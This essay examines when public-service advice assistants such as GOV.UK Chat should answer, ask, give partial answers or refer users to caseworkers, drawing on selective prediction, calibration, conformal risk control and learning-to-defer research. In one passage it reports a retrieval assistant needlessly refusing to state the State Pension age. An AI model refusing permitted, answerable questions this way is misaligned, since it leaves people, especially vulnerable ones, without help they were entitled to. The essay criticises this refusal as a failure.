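# When administrative advice assistants should abstain and refer vulnerable users to human caseworkers

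## What advice assistants do and who pays when they are wrong

Governments and charities use AI assistants to answer questions about public rules, such as who can claim a benefit, whether tax is due and how to apply for a visa. The assistants explain the rules to members of the public, or to advisers helping them, but do not decide cases. A wrong answer can still cause someone to lose income, face a penalty or lose their legal status. For some questions, the assistant may do better to abstain and refer the person to a caseworker, a human in an agency or charity who helps with individual cases. Referral is better only if the person reaches the caseworker and the caseworker gives a better answer than the assistant would.

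Britain's main example is GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, officially launched the assistant in its phone app in May 2026. Its report *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) found that demand has been strongest for answers on tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The same month, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which writes tax guidance for people on low incomes, tried the assistant on common tax questions. In one question in LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), a person with a pension of £33,000 asks whether they must give back their winter heating payment. The assistant replied: "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment."

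The Winter Fuel Payment is a yearly sum towards pensioners' heating bills. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, takes it back from people whose total income is over £35,000. A partner's income does not count under the official rules in *Winter Fuel Payment*. The charge does not taper, so a person with £36,000 loses the full £200 in an example from *PAYE14020* in HMRC's tax manual. All taxable income counts. In LITRG's worked example, this includes savings interest and state and workplace pensions, but not interest on an ISA (a tax-free savings account) or attendance allowance, a disability benefit.

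So the question did not include enough information to answer it. A pension of £33,000 leaves room for £2,000 of other taxable income, and a small part-time wage or the rent from a flat would use that up. The phrase "my pension" is also ambiguous. People who get the payment have reached State Pension age, so someone who means only their workplace pension may also have a State Pension of around £12,000, in which case the right answer is almost certainly yes. LITRG gave the reply some credit because it later suggested checking total income and linked to the correct guidance, but worried that some readers would stop at the first line.

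Two hundred pounds is a modest loss, and HMRC usually collects it by adjusting a tax code. But the same kind of question, in which one fact is given and another is missing, also arises when far more is at stake.

### Four possible responses

An assistant that receives the £33,000 question has four options.

1. It can answer, as GOV.UK Chat did. The answer holds for a person whose pension is their whole income, and nobody has checked whether it is.
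2. It can ask for the missing fact: what is your total taxable income for the year, counting the State Pension, wages, rent and savings interest?
3. It can give a partial answer, which states what the guidance covers and what it leaves open. Here that would be: HMRC takes the payment back if total taxable income is over £35,000; £33,000 is below that; any other taxable income counts too.
4. It can refer the person to a human. A cold referral gives them a phone number, link or address and leaves the rest to them. A warm handover connects them to a human directly and passes the conversation on.

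An assistant abstains when it gives no answer to the question asked. It often adds a referral, but it can also offer nothing else.

Asking is the best of these options for the winter fuel question. One number settles it for nearly everyone, and the person can probably find that number. A helpline adviser would have to ask for it too, after a wait, because government helplines take more than 100,000 calls a day, according to the official figure LITRG quotes. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that GOV.UK Chat gained the ability to ask clarifying questions after a pilot in which some users got no answer because of how they had phrased things. HMRC's earlier digital assistant already asked follow-on questions when people renewed tax credits. According to HMRC's *6 tips for building a genuinely helpful chatbot* (2022), the research behind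 that assistant found that people who think they are talking to a human often leave out key details that seem obvious to them. The person with the £33,000 pension also left out a key detail.

Clarifying questions don't help when the person cannot supply the fact, perhaps because they don't know whether attendance allowance counts or don't follow the question. A partial answer is then a decent fallback, and GOV.UK Chat can produce good ones. When LITRG asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return, the assistant gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income, noted that £5,000 was below it, and warned that other factors could still require a return. LITRG found this comprehensive and useful. The winter fuel question also involved comparing one income figure with a threshold that had other conditions attached, but the assistant went wrong there by opening with a verdict.

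Referral makes more sense when the person needs someone to weigh their case, look into their records or help them through the next step. Some people in the pilots wanted an adviser with access to their personal information. GOV.UK Chat cannot yet connect them to one, though the Government Digital Service is working on handing users over to departments' staff.

### How an assistant answers from official pages

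A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by predicting likely text from patterns in its training data. On its own, it can state a rule that is out of date or never existed. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant official pages and the model answers from them.

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describe how an assistant answers a question. The software splits the guidance into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's question in the same way and picks out the passages with the closest numbers. The software can therefore match a question about a "heating payment" to a page about the Winter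 Fuel Payment. The language model then receives the question and the passages, with an instruction to answer only from those passages, and writes a reply with links to its sources. In GOV.UK Chat, a language model also screens the reply before the user sees it.

All of this supplies the rule but not the person's other income, which no page on GOV.UK contains. The winter fuel reply linked to the correct guidance but still opened with an incorrect sentence, so better search would probably not have fixed it. Privacy rules make it harder to get these personal details. GOV.UK Chat tells users not to share personal information, while LITRG advises them to give as much information as possible. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but a user who follows the privacy warning may leave out the facts that determine how a rule applies.

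### Information, advice and decisions

GOV.UK Chat "does not attempt to provide advice", as the Government Digital Service put it at the launch. Among human services the distinction behind that phrase is fairly settled. The Welsh Government's *Information and advice quality framework* (2022), which sets standards for accredited services in Wales, counts handing someone a leaflet about help with council tax as information. The client knows more afterwards, and what to do next is up to them. Advice means diagnosing the client's problem, working out how the law applies to their specific circumstances, and identifying the dates by which they must act. (The framework puts guidance in between: going through the pros and cons of options without recommending one.)

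Immigration law draws a similar line and backs it with criminal penalties. The Immigration Advice Authority's *Immigration Assistance* (2025) gives the example of a Polish community group, which may hand out a booklet on the EU Settlement Scheme, the route by which EU citizens and their families could stay in Britain after Brexit. The group must register with the regulator before it can advise Anna, whose marriage to a Polish man has broken down, on her immigration status.

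In an official decision, an authority determines what a person gets, owes or may do, as HMRC does when it changes a tax code to recover a payment. GOV.UK Chat makes no such decisions.

Someone who asks "What is the income limit for the Winter Fuel Payment?" is asking for information. Once they add "my pension is £33,000", any direct reply applies the rule to their case, and "you do not need to give back" tells them what to do. By the Welsh definition this is advice, regardless of what the launch notice called it. The official descriptions support both labels, since DSIT's record says the tool gives "personalised answers" but also that it provides only summaries of guidance. The Welsh framework acknowledges that the boundary between information and advice can be a grey area even for human services.

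Whether a service is labelled advice, information or guidance affects who bears the loss when it is wrong. Under the Welsh framework, a provider of advice is liable for the suitability of what it recommends, while a provider of information or guidance is responsible for its accuracy but not for what the client then decides. With GOV.UK Chat, the user bears the loss. LITRG stresses that taxpayers remain responsible for complying with the tax rules, and the consumer organisation Which? warns that someone who acts on a wrong reply still owes the tax and could face a penalty.

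Good advice also covers things the person did not think to ask about. In one of the Welsh Government's examples, a client asks whether she can get help with caring for an elderly neighbour. The adviser runs a benefit check, sees that she may qualify for carer's allowance, and tells her to get a claim form to protect her potential date of claim. She had not asked about the date, and an assistant that answered only her question could cost her weeks of payments.

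### Who is vulnerable

A vulnerable user is someone whose circumstances, temporary or permanent, make an error more likely, more harmful or harder to correct. The definition is based on circumstances because types of person are a poor guide. HMRC's *CH201360*, guidance for staff who check people's tax affairs, says there is no typical vulnerable customer and that redundancy, bereavement or the end of a relationship can make someone vulnerable, sometimes briefly. The Government Debt Management Function's *Debt Management Vulnerability Toolkit for service and policy managers V2* tells public bodies that collect debts to keep asking "Vulnerable to what?" It also warns that an organisation's own processes can make people vulnerable.

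Users of an advice assistant can be vulnerable because of their circumstances or the question they are asking. A person with no savings is vulnerable to a bill for a few hundred pounds that another household could easily pay. Poor health makes it harder to wait in phone queues to get a mistake corrected, and limited English makes it easier to miss a caveat. When there is a deadline, even a short delay can cause someone to lose a right, and a person with insecure immigration status may lose permission to stay in the country. Vulnerability can also be limited to one question, as it may be for a solicitor whose claim expires tomorrow.

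An assistant has only what the user types, so it cannot detect most of this. HMRC responded in 2022 by keeping its digital assistant off the web pages for people who need extra support and sending them straight to a human on webchat. HMRC also has an extra support team, which LITRG's *HMRC's extra support team* describes as a small group of specially trained advisers who can spend more time with each person. These arrangements help people who find them, but a newly bereaved person who types a tax question into an ordinary chat box may never come across either.

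### Wrong answers, omissions and needless refusals

The most obvious failure is a false statement. LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether capital gains tax, which is charged on the rise in an asset's value, would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. It said no. But the tax rules generally treat such a gift as if the house had been sold at market value, so tax may be due. Someone who relied on the answer could give away the house and then owe tax on a gain that brought in no cash, and they could not take the house back without their sister's agreement.

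A false statement about a welfare benefit can stop someone from claiming it. Guardian's Allowance is a benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. In tests by the Open Data Institute, a British research body, the OpenAI model GPT-OSS-20B wrongly limited it to guardians of a child who has died. A grieving relative might believe this and not apply, and a later claim may not recover the money for the months in between. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) warn in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* that errors in answers about government services can do severe and probably invisible harm. The harm would be invisible here because a person who never claims has no refusal to appeal against and little reason to complain.

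An omission can change the outcome even when every sentence in the reply is true. The Immigration Advice Authority gives the example of Lorena, who lives in London with her Portuguese husband, is having cancer treatment and speaks limited English. She knew she had to apply to the EU Settlement Scheme that year, but not that the deadline was 30 June 2021. She could still apply late, but she had to gather extensive medical evidence while ill, for a legal adviser whose language she struggled to follow. An assistant that accurately explained how to apply but left out the deadline would have put her in the same position.

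Some omissions begin in the official text. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title word for government explanations of the law that are clear and simple but do not flag the underlying complexity. They argue that automated legal guidance inherently relies on simplexity. US federal agencies' chatbots help millions of people but can also oversimplify the law, according to the University of North Carolina School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025). Retrieval offers little protection, because an assistant that answers faithfully from a simplified page repeats the simplification.

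A needless refusal leaves the person without help that the assistant could have given. Kowalczyk, in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, reproduces a real reply from a retrieval system connected to all GOV.UK content. A user had asked for the State Pension age, and the system replied that it had no specific information about it and linked to an online checker. The published age is 66 for most people, rising in stages to 67 between May 2026 and March 2028.

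That reply would pass a test that counted only false statements about the rules. It is a nuisance for a user with time and fluent English, who has to open one more page, but someone who is ill, or who found the first question hard to write, may give up. HMRC's designers trained their assistant to recognise common subjects outside its scope and redirect people to appropriate help, so that nobody was left without a next step. If that help is a phone line that nobody answers, the person is no better off than after the refusal.

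## Deciding when to answer: the theory of selective prediction

Selective prediction is a method for deciding when an assistant should answer or abstain. The assistant scores its confidence in an answer and gives the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out where that threshold should lie for machines that recognise patterns.

### Chow's rule

Suppose the assistant has drafted an answer, and p is the probability that the answer is right. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs W, and abstaining costs A regardless of what the answer would have been. On average, answering costs (1 − p) × W. It is the cheaper choice when

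(1 − p) × W < A

or, rearranged, when p is greater than 1 − A/W.

Suppose a wrong answer about a benefit costs the claimant £500, and a referral costs £25 in waiting and staff time. Then A/W is 5%, and the assistant should answer only if it is more than 95% confident. At 90% confidence, answering would cost £50 on average, twice as much as referring. If the error would cost £2,000 instead, the threshold would rise to 98.75%, so an assistant that is 96% confident should refer this question even though it should answer the £500 one.

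W is the extra loss that the error causes, which can differ from the sum at stake. Someone over the income limit has to give back the £200 winter fuel payment whatever an assistant tells them, so a wrong reply mostly leaves them unprepared for the bill. But a relative who doesn't claim Guardian's Allowance because of a wrong reply loses the allowance. W is also higher for a person with no savings. A is £25 only if the person reaches a caseworker who answers correctly.

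In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) applied the rule using real dollar costs. They ran language models on 100 invented US tax cases and charged $270 for each refusal, the average amount an American spends on filing a return. If a model set the tax too high, they charged the whole overpayment. If it set the tax too low, they charged the official penalty of 20% of the shortfall, but only when the shortfall exceeded both $5,000 and a tenth of the tax due.

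DeepSeek-R1 answered all 100 cases and got 26 wrong, at an average cost of $304 per case. Refusing every case would have cost less. Accepting an answer only when two separate attempts agreed reduced the errors to 12, with 22 refusals, and lowered the average cost to $94. Under the same rule, GPT-5's errors fell from 24 to 9, with 18 refusals, but its costs were so uncertain that the saving could be due to chance. Errors by OpenAI's o3 fell from 44 to 17, but its average cost was still $3,472 per case, or nearly $20,000 for each remaining error. A rule that assigns the same cost to every error would not have identified these as unusually expensive.

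### Coverage and selective risk

Often nobody can put a price on an error. What does it cost to lose permission to stay in a country? Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, made this objection about self-driving cars, and worked instead with two quantities that anyone can count. Let f(x) be the system's answer to question x, and let g(x) be 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. Then

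coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / coverage

where E is the average over all questions and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If an assistant receives 1,000 questions, answers 800 and gets 32 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 4%.

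A stricter threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk too. Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced in 2010. Geifman and El-Yaniv plotted it for a program that sorts small photographs into ten types. The program was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it answered everything. Keeping the error rate below 5% reduced coverage to 96%, a 3% target reduced it to 90%, and a 1% target reduced it to 79%. If the confidence scores had been random, the curve would have been flat, and abstaining would have reduced the number of answers without making the remaining ones more accurate.

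*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the risk-coverage curve. A service can set the highest risk it will accept and answer as many questions as possible within that limit, or set the lowest coverage it will accept and keep risk as low as possible at that level. An agency whose helpline can take only 100 referrals for every 1,000 questions has to use the second method, because its assistant must answer at least 900 of them even if the resulting error rate is higher than the agency would like.

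There is also a limit that no confidence score can beat. Suppose an assistant would get 24% of questions wrong if it answered them all, and the target is 10%. Even a perfect score, which removed only wrong answers, would have to remove enough of them to bring the rest down to 10%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum as

(overall error rate − target) / (1 − target)

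which here is 15.6% of questions. Real scores also remove right answers, so real systems have to abstain more than this. The sum is worth doing first, since it needs only the overall error rate and can rule out a target before anyone designs a threshold.

### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. The simplest score combines these probabilities across the answer. It requires no extra runs of the model, but it measures how predictable the wording is. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, note that it can be a poor guide to correctness when an answer can be phrased in many acceptable ways. For example, probability is split between "You may have to pay it back" and "HMRC could recover the payment", so each looks less certain than the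 point they both make. A false statement can also score well if its phrasing is very common.

Asking the same question several times avoids the wording problem. Semantic entropy, a popular version of this method, groups the replies by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. If ten replies all mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, and it rises as their meanings diverge. This detects guesses, because they tend to vary each time, but misses mistakes the model makes every time. An assistant that always treats "my pension is £33,000" as the person's whole income would give the same wrong reply ten times, with an entropy of zero.

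Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found such errors in practice. They tested four small models on trivia and medical questions. For one, Qwen3-4B, many trivia answers, both right and wrong, had zero entropy, so no entropy threshold could separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Another model, using entropy scores to decide when to abstain, could get its error rate on biomedical questions down to 15% only by answering hardly any of them.

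The researchers then added a correctness probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and is trained on marked examples to predict which answers tend to be right. The combined score did better in most tests, but the probe did not reliably help semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions, where the models were already weak. The tests used short answers from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers say larger models may fail differently. However, agreement measures consistency, and a model of any size can be consistently wrong.

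The model can also state its own confidence. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) asked models to decide, before trying a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. Models attempted too many problems they could not solve, and better prompts did not fix this. Training that rewarded correct self-assessments raised Qwen3-4B's score for telling apart the maths problems it could and could not solve from 0.51 to 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking agreement among five full answers scored 0.78, so the trained judgement was about as good and needed much less computation. On science questions it reached only 0.64. A cruder form of training, which taught the model the right labels, would not suit a benefits assistant because it left the model with 13% of its original ability at maths.

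Finally, software can check a draft against the official text. In the nearest experiment, *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models US tax cases along with the relevant law. They removed a figure from some cases, such as the person's income, and inserted a contradiction in others, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately. The four most accurate models generally abstained when the figure was missing, but when the facts conflicted, they still gave the original case's answer 63% to 76% of the time. When asked in a separate step only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Abstaining on those flags lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most about 5 percentage points.

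That is an easy and useful safeguard, but it would miss some errors in advice. An answer that repeats an oversimplified official page will still match that page. A missing income figure is also easy to notice, but the winter fuel question included one. To spot the problem there, a checker has to suspect that the person has a State Pension they didn't mention.

### Calibration

Chow's rule assumes that p is a real probability, so it is reliable only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers a calibrated system gives with 90% confidence, 90% are right. If an assistant reports 96% confidence on answers that are right only 80% of the time, it will answer the £500 question under the rule, at an average cost of £100, when a referral would have cost £25.

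Errors of this size are common. Across six open-weight models and eight datasets, Kotte found average confidence between 74% and 97%, while error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. The models were most overconfident on the tasks where they were most often wrong.

To measure calibration, testers sort answers into bands by confidence, compare each band's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps. This requires knowing which answers are right. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that this requirement is unavoidable by comparing two systems that produce identical answers with identical confidence, one calibrated and the other badly overconfident. Because their output is the same, neither the model itself nor a second model acting as judge can identify the calibrated system without the true answers.

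Wang also shows that measuring calibration gets harder as systems improve, because there are fewer errors to learn from. At a 1% error rate, a test needs at least on the order of 100 marked answers to detect a confidence gap as large as the error rate itself, and the number grows quickly for smaller gaps. Wang estimates that the smallest calibration error a test could reliably measure on a general-knowledge benchmark of about 14,000 questions is nearly 3 percentage points. That is coarse for the £2,000 question, where the whole margin for error is 1.25 points.

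An assistant can use a threshold even if its confidence scores aren't calibrated. As Geifman and El-Yaniv point out, the scores only have to rank answers roughly by risk, with riskier answers lower. Testers can then measure how many errors lie above each threshold.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Picking the threshold that looks best on a test set is risky because a few lucky answers can make a loose threshold look safe. Conformal risk control is a way to account for this luck. The original paper, *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), deals with losses that never rise as the system becomes more cautious. One such loss is the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, since a stricter threshold can remove wrong answers but never adds any.

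Testers run the system on n held-out questions, which were not used to build it, and count the wrong answers at each threshold. They add one, as if the next user were certain to get a wrong answer, and divide by n + 1. Then they choose the loosest threshold at which the result is within the target. With 500 questions and a target of 2%, this allows up to nine wrong answers, because 10/501 is just under 2%. The next user's chance of getting a wrong answer is then at most 2%. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, this is an average over possible test sets as well as over users, so an unlucky test set can still produce a threshold that is too loose.

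However, this controls wrong answers as a share of all questions. An assistant that answers 100 questions out of 1,000 and gets 20 wrong meets the 2% target, but one in five of its answers is wrong. Someone who receives an answer needs that second share, the selective risk, to be low. Selective risk can rise when the threshold gets stricter, because removing a correct answer increases the share of wrong ones among those left. Lin and Dong show that the standard theorem therefore does not cover selective risk. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such losses by requiring stability, which means roughly that adding or removing one held-out question should hardly change the result.

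The more common solution is to calculate a cautious upper limit on selective risk, and several 2026 papers also call this conformal risk control. Dong and Shinnou (2026) explain how to do this most clearly in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*.

1. Collect questions like the ones users will ask, with the right answers.
2. Run the finished assistant on them, and record its confidence in each answer and whether the answer was wrong.
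3. Draw up a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
4. For each candidate, count the answers above the threshold and the errors among them, and calculate an upper limit for the true error rate.
5. Choose the candidate that answers the most questions while its upper limit stays within the target. If there isn't one, the target is unattainable with that assistant and that score.

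The upper limit in step 4 is the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the test. For 95% confidence, it is the rate at which luck would produce so few errors only 5% of the time. When the test finds no errors at all, the limit b solves

(1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05

where n is the number of answers. To establish that the error rate is under 1%, testers need 0.99ⁿ to be below 0.05, and the smallest n that manages it is 299. So the assistant has to give 299 answers in a row without an error. If it makes one error, the requirement rises to 473 answers.

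Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so Dong and Shinnou divide the 5% among the candidates. With ten candidates, the required number of answers rises from 299 to 528. An assistant with 80% coverage would need 660 questions to produce that many answers, and an expert would have to establish the right answer to each question under the rules in force.

These methods can certify the quality of an assistant's answers, but they cannot make a weak assistant strong. Even with a target error rate of 15%, which is far too high for benefits advice, Lin and Dong's systems could answer only 46% of conversational questions and 59% of medical ones. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides guarantees for both the share of questions answered and the share of answers that are right. Across six datasets, its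 best method's answers were right 75% of the time on average. These were mostly hard tests for small models, and a good assistant using official pages should do better.

### What breaks the guarantee

All of these methods assume that future questions are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that if someone shuffled the two sets together, nobody could tell which set a question came from. Scheduled changes to public rules break this assumption. The State Pension age is now rising in stages, so a reply of "66" that testers marked right in early 2026 becomes wrong for more and more people, while the assistant may stay just as confident in it. Updating the official page helps if the software fetches the new version, but the old test results still describe how the assistant did under the old rules.

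New kinds of question cause similar problems. Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's overall error rate was above the target. In 14 of them, the error rate among the questions the model answered also exceeded the target. A method that continually adjusts the threshold did no better on these transfers, although it worked well when the change was gradual. It also requires feedback on whether each answer was right, which a benefits assistant seldom gets.

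Even a change in the mix of familiar questions can make a threshold unreliable. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a threshold on school science questions of which a third were hard, then raised the share of hard ones to a half. For one model, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials, compared with 11% without the change. Even the 11% was above the guaranteed limit of 5%, which they attributed to the small number of held-out questions. An agency could cause this kind of shift by improving a web page so that people with easy questions no longer need to ask.

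The same study shows that a threshold can become unreliable when developers change the assistant. Rewording the instructions to make the model reason step by step raised the error rate from 7% to 20% when the threshold stayed the same. Setting a new threshold brought the error rate back to 7%, but the model then answered only 36% of questions.

The last problem is wrong labels, and their effect depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, the method answered 57% of questions, down from 85%. At 10% it answered almost nothing. Most answers are good, so random mistakes mostly mark good answers as bad, which makes the method abstain more often. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If the people marking the test accept "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" because it agrees with the page, they will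 do so every time, and the guarantee will cover an assistant that keeps making that error.

### How an average hides a group

The assistant with 80% coverage and 4% selective risk looks respectable. Now split its 1,000 questions into routine and complex ones.

| Questions | Asked | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 700 | 14 | 87.5% | 2% |
| Complex | 200 | 100 | 18 | 50% | 18% |
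| All | 1,000 | 800 | 32 | 80% | 4% |

Complex questions account for an eighth of the answers but more than half of the errors. If a wrong answer costs £500, answering a complex question costs £90 on average, while referring it costs £25. The assistant therefore still answers too many complex questions, even though it already abstains on half of them. Of the people who ask a complex question, 41% get a right answer from the assistant, compared with 86% of those who ask a routine one. People who are ill, have irregular earnings or hold a temporary visa probably ask more of the complex questions, because more conditions apply to their cases.

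Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that raising the threshold for everyone can widen the gap between groups. They studied five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a model can do well on average by learning a shortcut. One task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition may have gone unnoticed.

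On every dataset, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained much less. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage to 50% raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell. This happens because models that rely on a shortcut make confident errors in groups where the shortcut fails. A higher threshold removes the least confident answers first, and in those groups many of these answers were right.

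Jones and colleagues had the most success when they first trained models to be about equally accurate for every group. Raising the threshold then helped all the groups. But this training requires a group label for each example, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that researchers usually check only broad groups and so miss differences between smaller ones.

The other approach is to set a separate threshold for each group. Salem and colleagues did this for easy, medium and hard questions. They applied a correction so that the guarantee held for all groups at once, and fell back to the general threshold where it was safe. For two of their three models, the error rate never exceeded the 10% target in 500 trials. Coverage fell from 85% to 48% for one of these models and from 69% to 47% for the other. The third model had poor confidence scores, and its coverage fell from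 29% to 8%.

Setting a separate threshold for each group also requires data from every group. Salem and colleagues left out any group with fewer than 30 marked examples, because below roughly that number even a model that makes no errors cannot be shown to have an error rate under 10%. When they moved one model to a new set of questions, 25 marked examples were too few to certify any threshold. With 50, the model could answer 28% of the questions, and with 500, 70%.

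A target of 1% is much more demanding. A service that wanted 95% confidence for ten groups together, with one threshold fixed in advance for each, would need 528 error-free answers in each group, or 5,280 in total. If it drew its test questions at random, it would need 20 times as many answers overall as it needed from a group that made up 5% of users, by Wang's calculation. The service can avoid this by deliberately collecting questions from that group, for example from a charity's casework.

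An assistant can apply the stricter threshold for a group only if it recognises that group when a user asks a question. It can usually tell from the wording that a question is about immigration or self-employment, but it often cannot tell that the user is ill or reads English with difficulty.

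## Deciding when to refer: the theory when human help is scarce and imperfect

Applying Chow's rule requires setting a cost for not answering. The £25 used in the earlier examples did not include the risk that a person gives up before anyone answers the phone, or reaches a caseworker who gives wrong advice.

### What a referral costs

Let w be the cost of waiting, d the chance that the person never gets through, N their loss from having no help, and h the caseworker's error rate. W is still the cost of a wrong answer. On average, a referral costs

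w + (d × N) + ((1 − d) × h × W)

and the assistant should answer only if (1 − p) × W, the average cost of answering, is lower. The table works through three cases with invented figures. In each, waiting costs £10 and caseworkers get 10% of answers wrong.

| | Ordinary user, cold referral | Vulnerable user, cold referral | Vulnerable user, warm handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong answer (W) | £500 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
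| Loss from having no help (N) | £400 | £1,600 | £1,600 |
| Chance of never getting through (d) | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| Average cost of referral | £165 | £910 | £280 |
| Answer if confidence is above | 67% | 55% | 86% |

For the ordinary user, the £165 consists of £10 for waiting, £120 for the risk of getting no help (30% of £400) and £35 for the risk that the caseworker is wrong. That is 33% of the £500 at stake, so the assistant should answer if it is more than 67% confident.

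An assistant should be more cautious with a vulnerable user, as most agencies would want, only if referral is likely to get that user help. When the assistant can offer only a phone number, the threshold for answering falls to about 55%, because a vulnerable user is more likely to give up, perhaps due to illness or paying for the call by the minute. A wrong answer is four times as harmful to a vulnerable user, but so is getting no help. If vulnerable and other users both had a 30% chance of never getting through, their thresholds would therefore be almost the same, at 67% and 68.5%. A warm handover removes most of the risk that the vulnerable user gives up, and the threshold rises to 86%.

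Even a perfect phone line would not raise the threshold above 89.5% here, because the caseworkers are right only 90% of the time. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same limit for a language model that can hand its work to a stronger one. The threshold is the helper's accuracy minus the ratio of the loss from a handover to the loss from an error. The formula has no d because the stronger model always responds.

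At the 55% threshold, the assistant should not state an answer as certain, because the answer is nearly as likely to be wrong as right. Answering at that confidence costs £900 on average and a cold referral £910, so both options are bad. A partial answer combined with a referral would be better. The assistant can state the deadline and how to protect the claim, say what it cannot settle, and refer the person to a caseworker for the rest. If this halves the loss for people who never get through, to £800, the referral costs £510 on average, and answering without a referral is cheaper only above 74.5% confidence.

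An agency can also reduce N. *Strengthening Creditor referrals to debt advice*, a toolkit from the Money and Pensions Service, reports that the phone company EE puts a customer's account on hold for 30 days when it refers them for debt help. A benefits agency could likewise suspend recovery of an overpayment from the moment of referral, so that a slow helpline would do less damage.

Two of the formula's inputs are easy to get wrong. People who never get through leave few records, so an agency may underestimate d. The value of h should be the caseworkers' error rate on the questions the assistant refers, which are probably harder than the ones they usually answer.

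### Learning to defer

Using one average for h treats caseworkers as equally good at everything. Learning to defer drops that assumption by training or tuning a system to refer a case when a human is likely to do better on it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduces the method with the example of a skin cancer model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. The model would normally refer these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the diagnosis itself, even when its confidence is low. The paper proves that abstaining at a fixed penalty is a special case of this method, in which the human does equally well on every case. It also concludes that if the human is biased against a group, a less biased model should refer fewer of that group's cases.

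Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the rule in its simplest form. If every error costs the same and asking is free, the system should pass a case on when the human is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. They also showed how to train a system to do this:

1. Collect cases with the right answer and the answer a human gave.
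2. Add "defer" to the system's list of possible answers.
3. Where the human was right, reward both the right answer and "defer". Where the human was wrong, reward only the right answer.

The system then concentrates on cases that humans get wrong, which matters most for a small model because it cannot learn everything. In Mozannar and Sontag's constructed example, a simple model trained alone on two groups of cases would probably fit neither well. It can leave one group to the human and learn the other if it is trained alongside someone who always gets the first group right.

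An advice service would struggle to collect that training data because it rarely has marked answers from both a caseworker and the assistant to the same question. An easier method leaves the assistant unchanged. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) used one program to predict the algorithm's errors on a set of images and another to predict humans' errors, then sent humans the images where the algorithm's predicted error most exceeded theirs. This worked better than sending them the images on which the algorithm was least certain, although that also helped.

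An agency could do something similar for each topic by grading a sample of answers from caseworkers and from the assistant. If caseworkers get 70% of overpayment questions right and the assistant gets 80%, referring those questions would make the answers worse. But the comparison has to account for access to records, because a caseworker who can open the claimant's file may settle a question that neither they nor the assistant could answer from the guidance alone.

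### When there are too few caseworkers

Suppose two people need help and a caseworker has time for one. On the first person's question, the assistant has an 80% chance of being right and the caseworker 98%. On the second person's, the figures are 60% and 65%. Referring the first person gives an average of 1.58 right answers out of two, while referring the second gives 1.45, because the caseworker raises the chance of a right answer by 18 percentage points on the first question and only 5 on the second. A rule based on the assistant's confidence would refer the second person instead.

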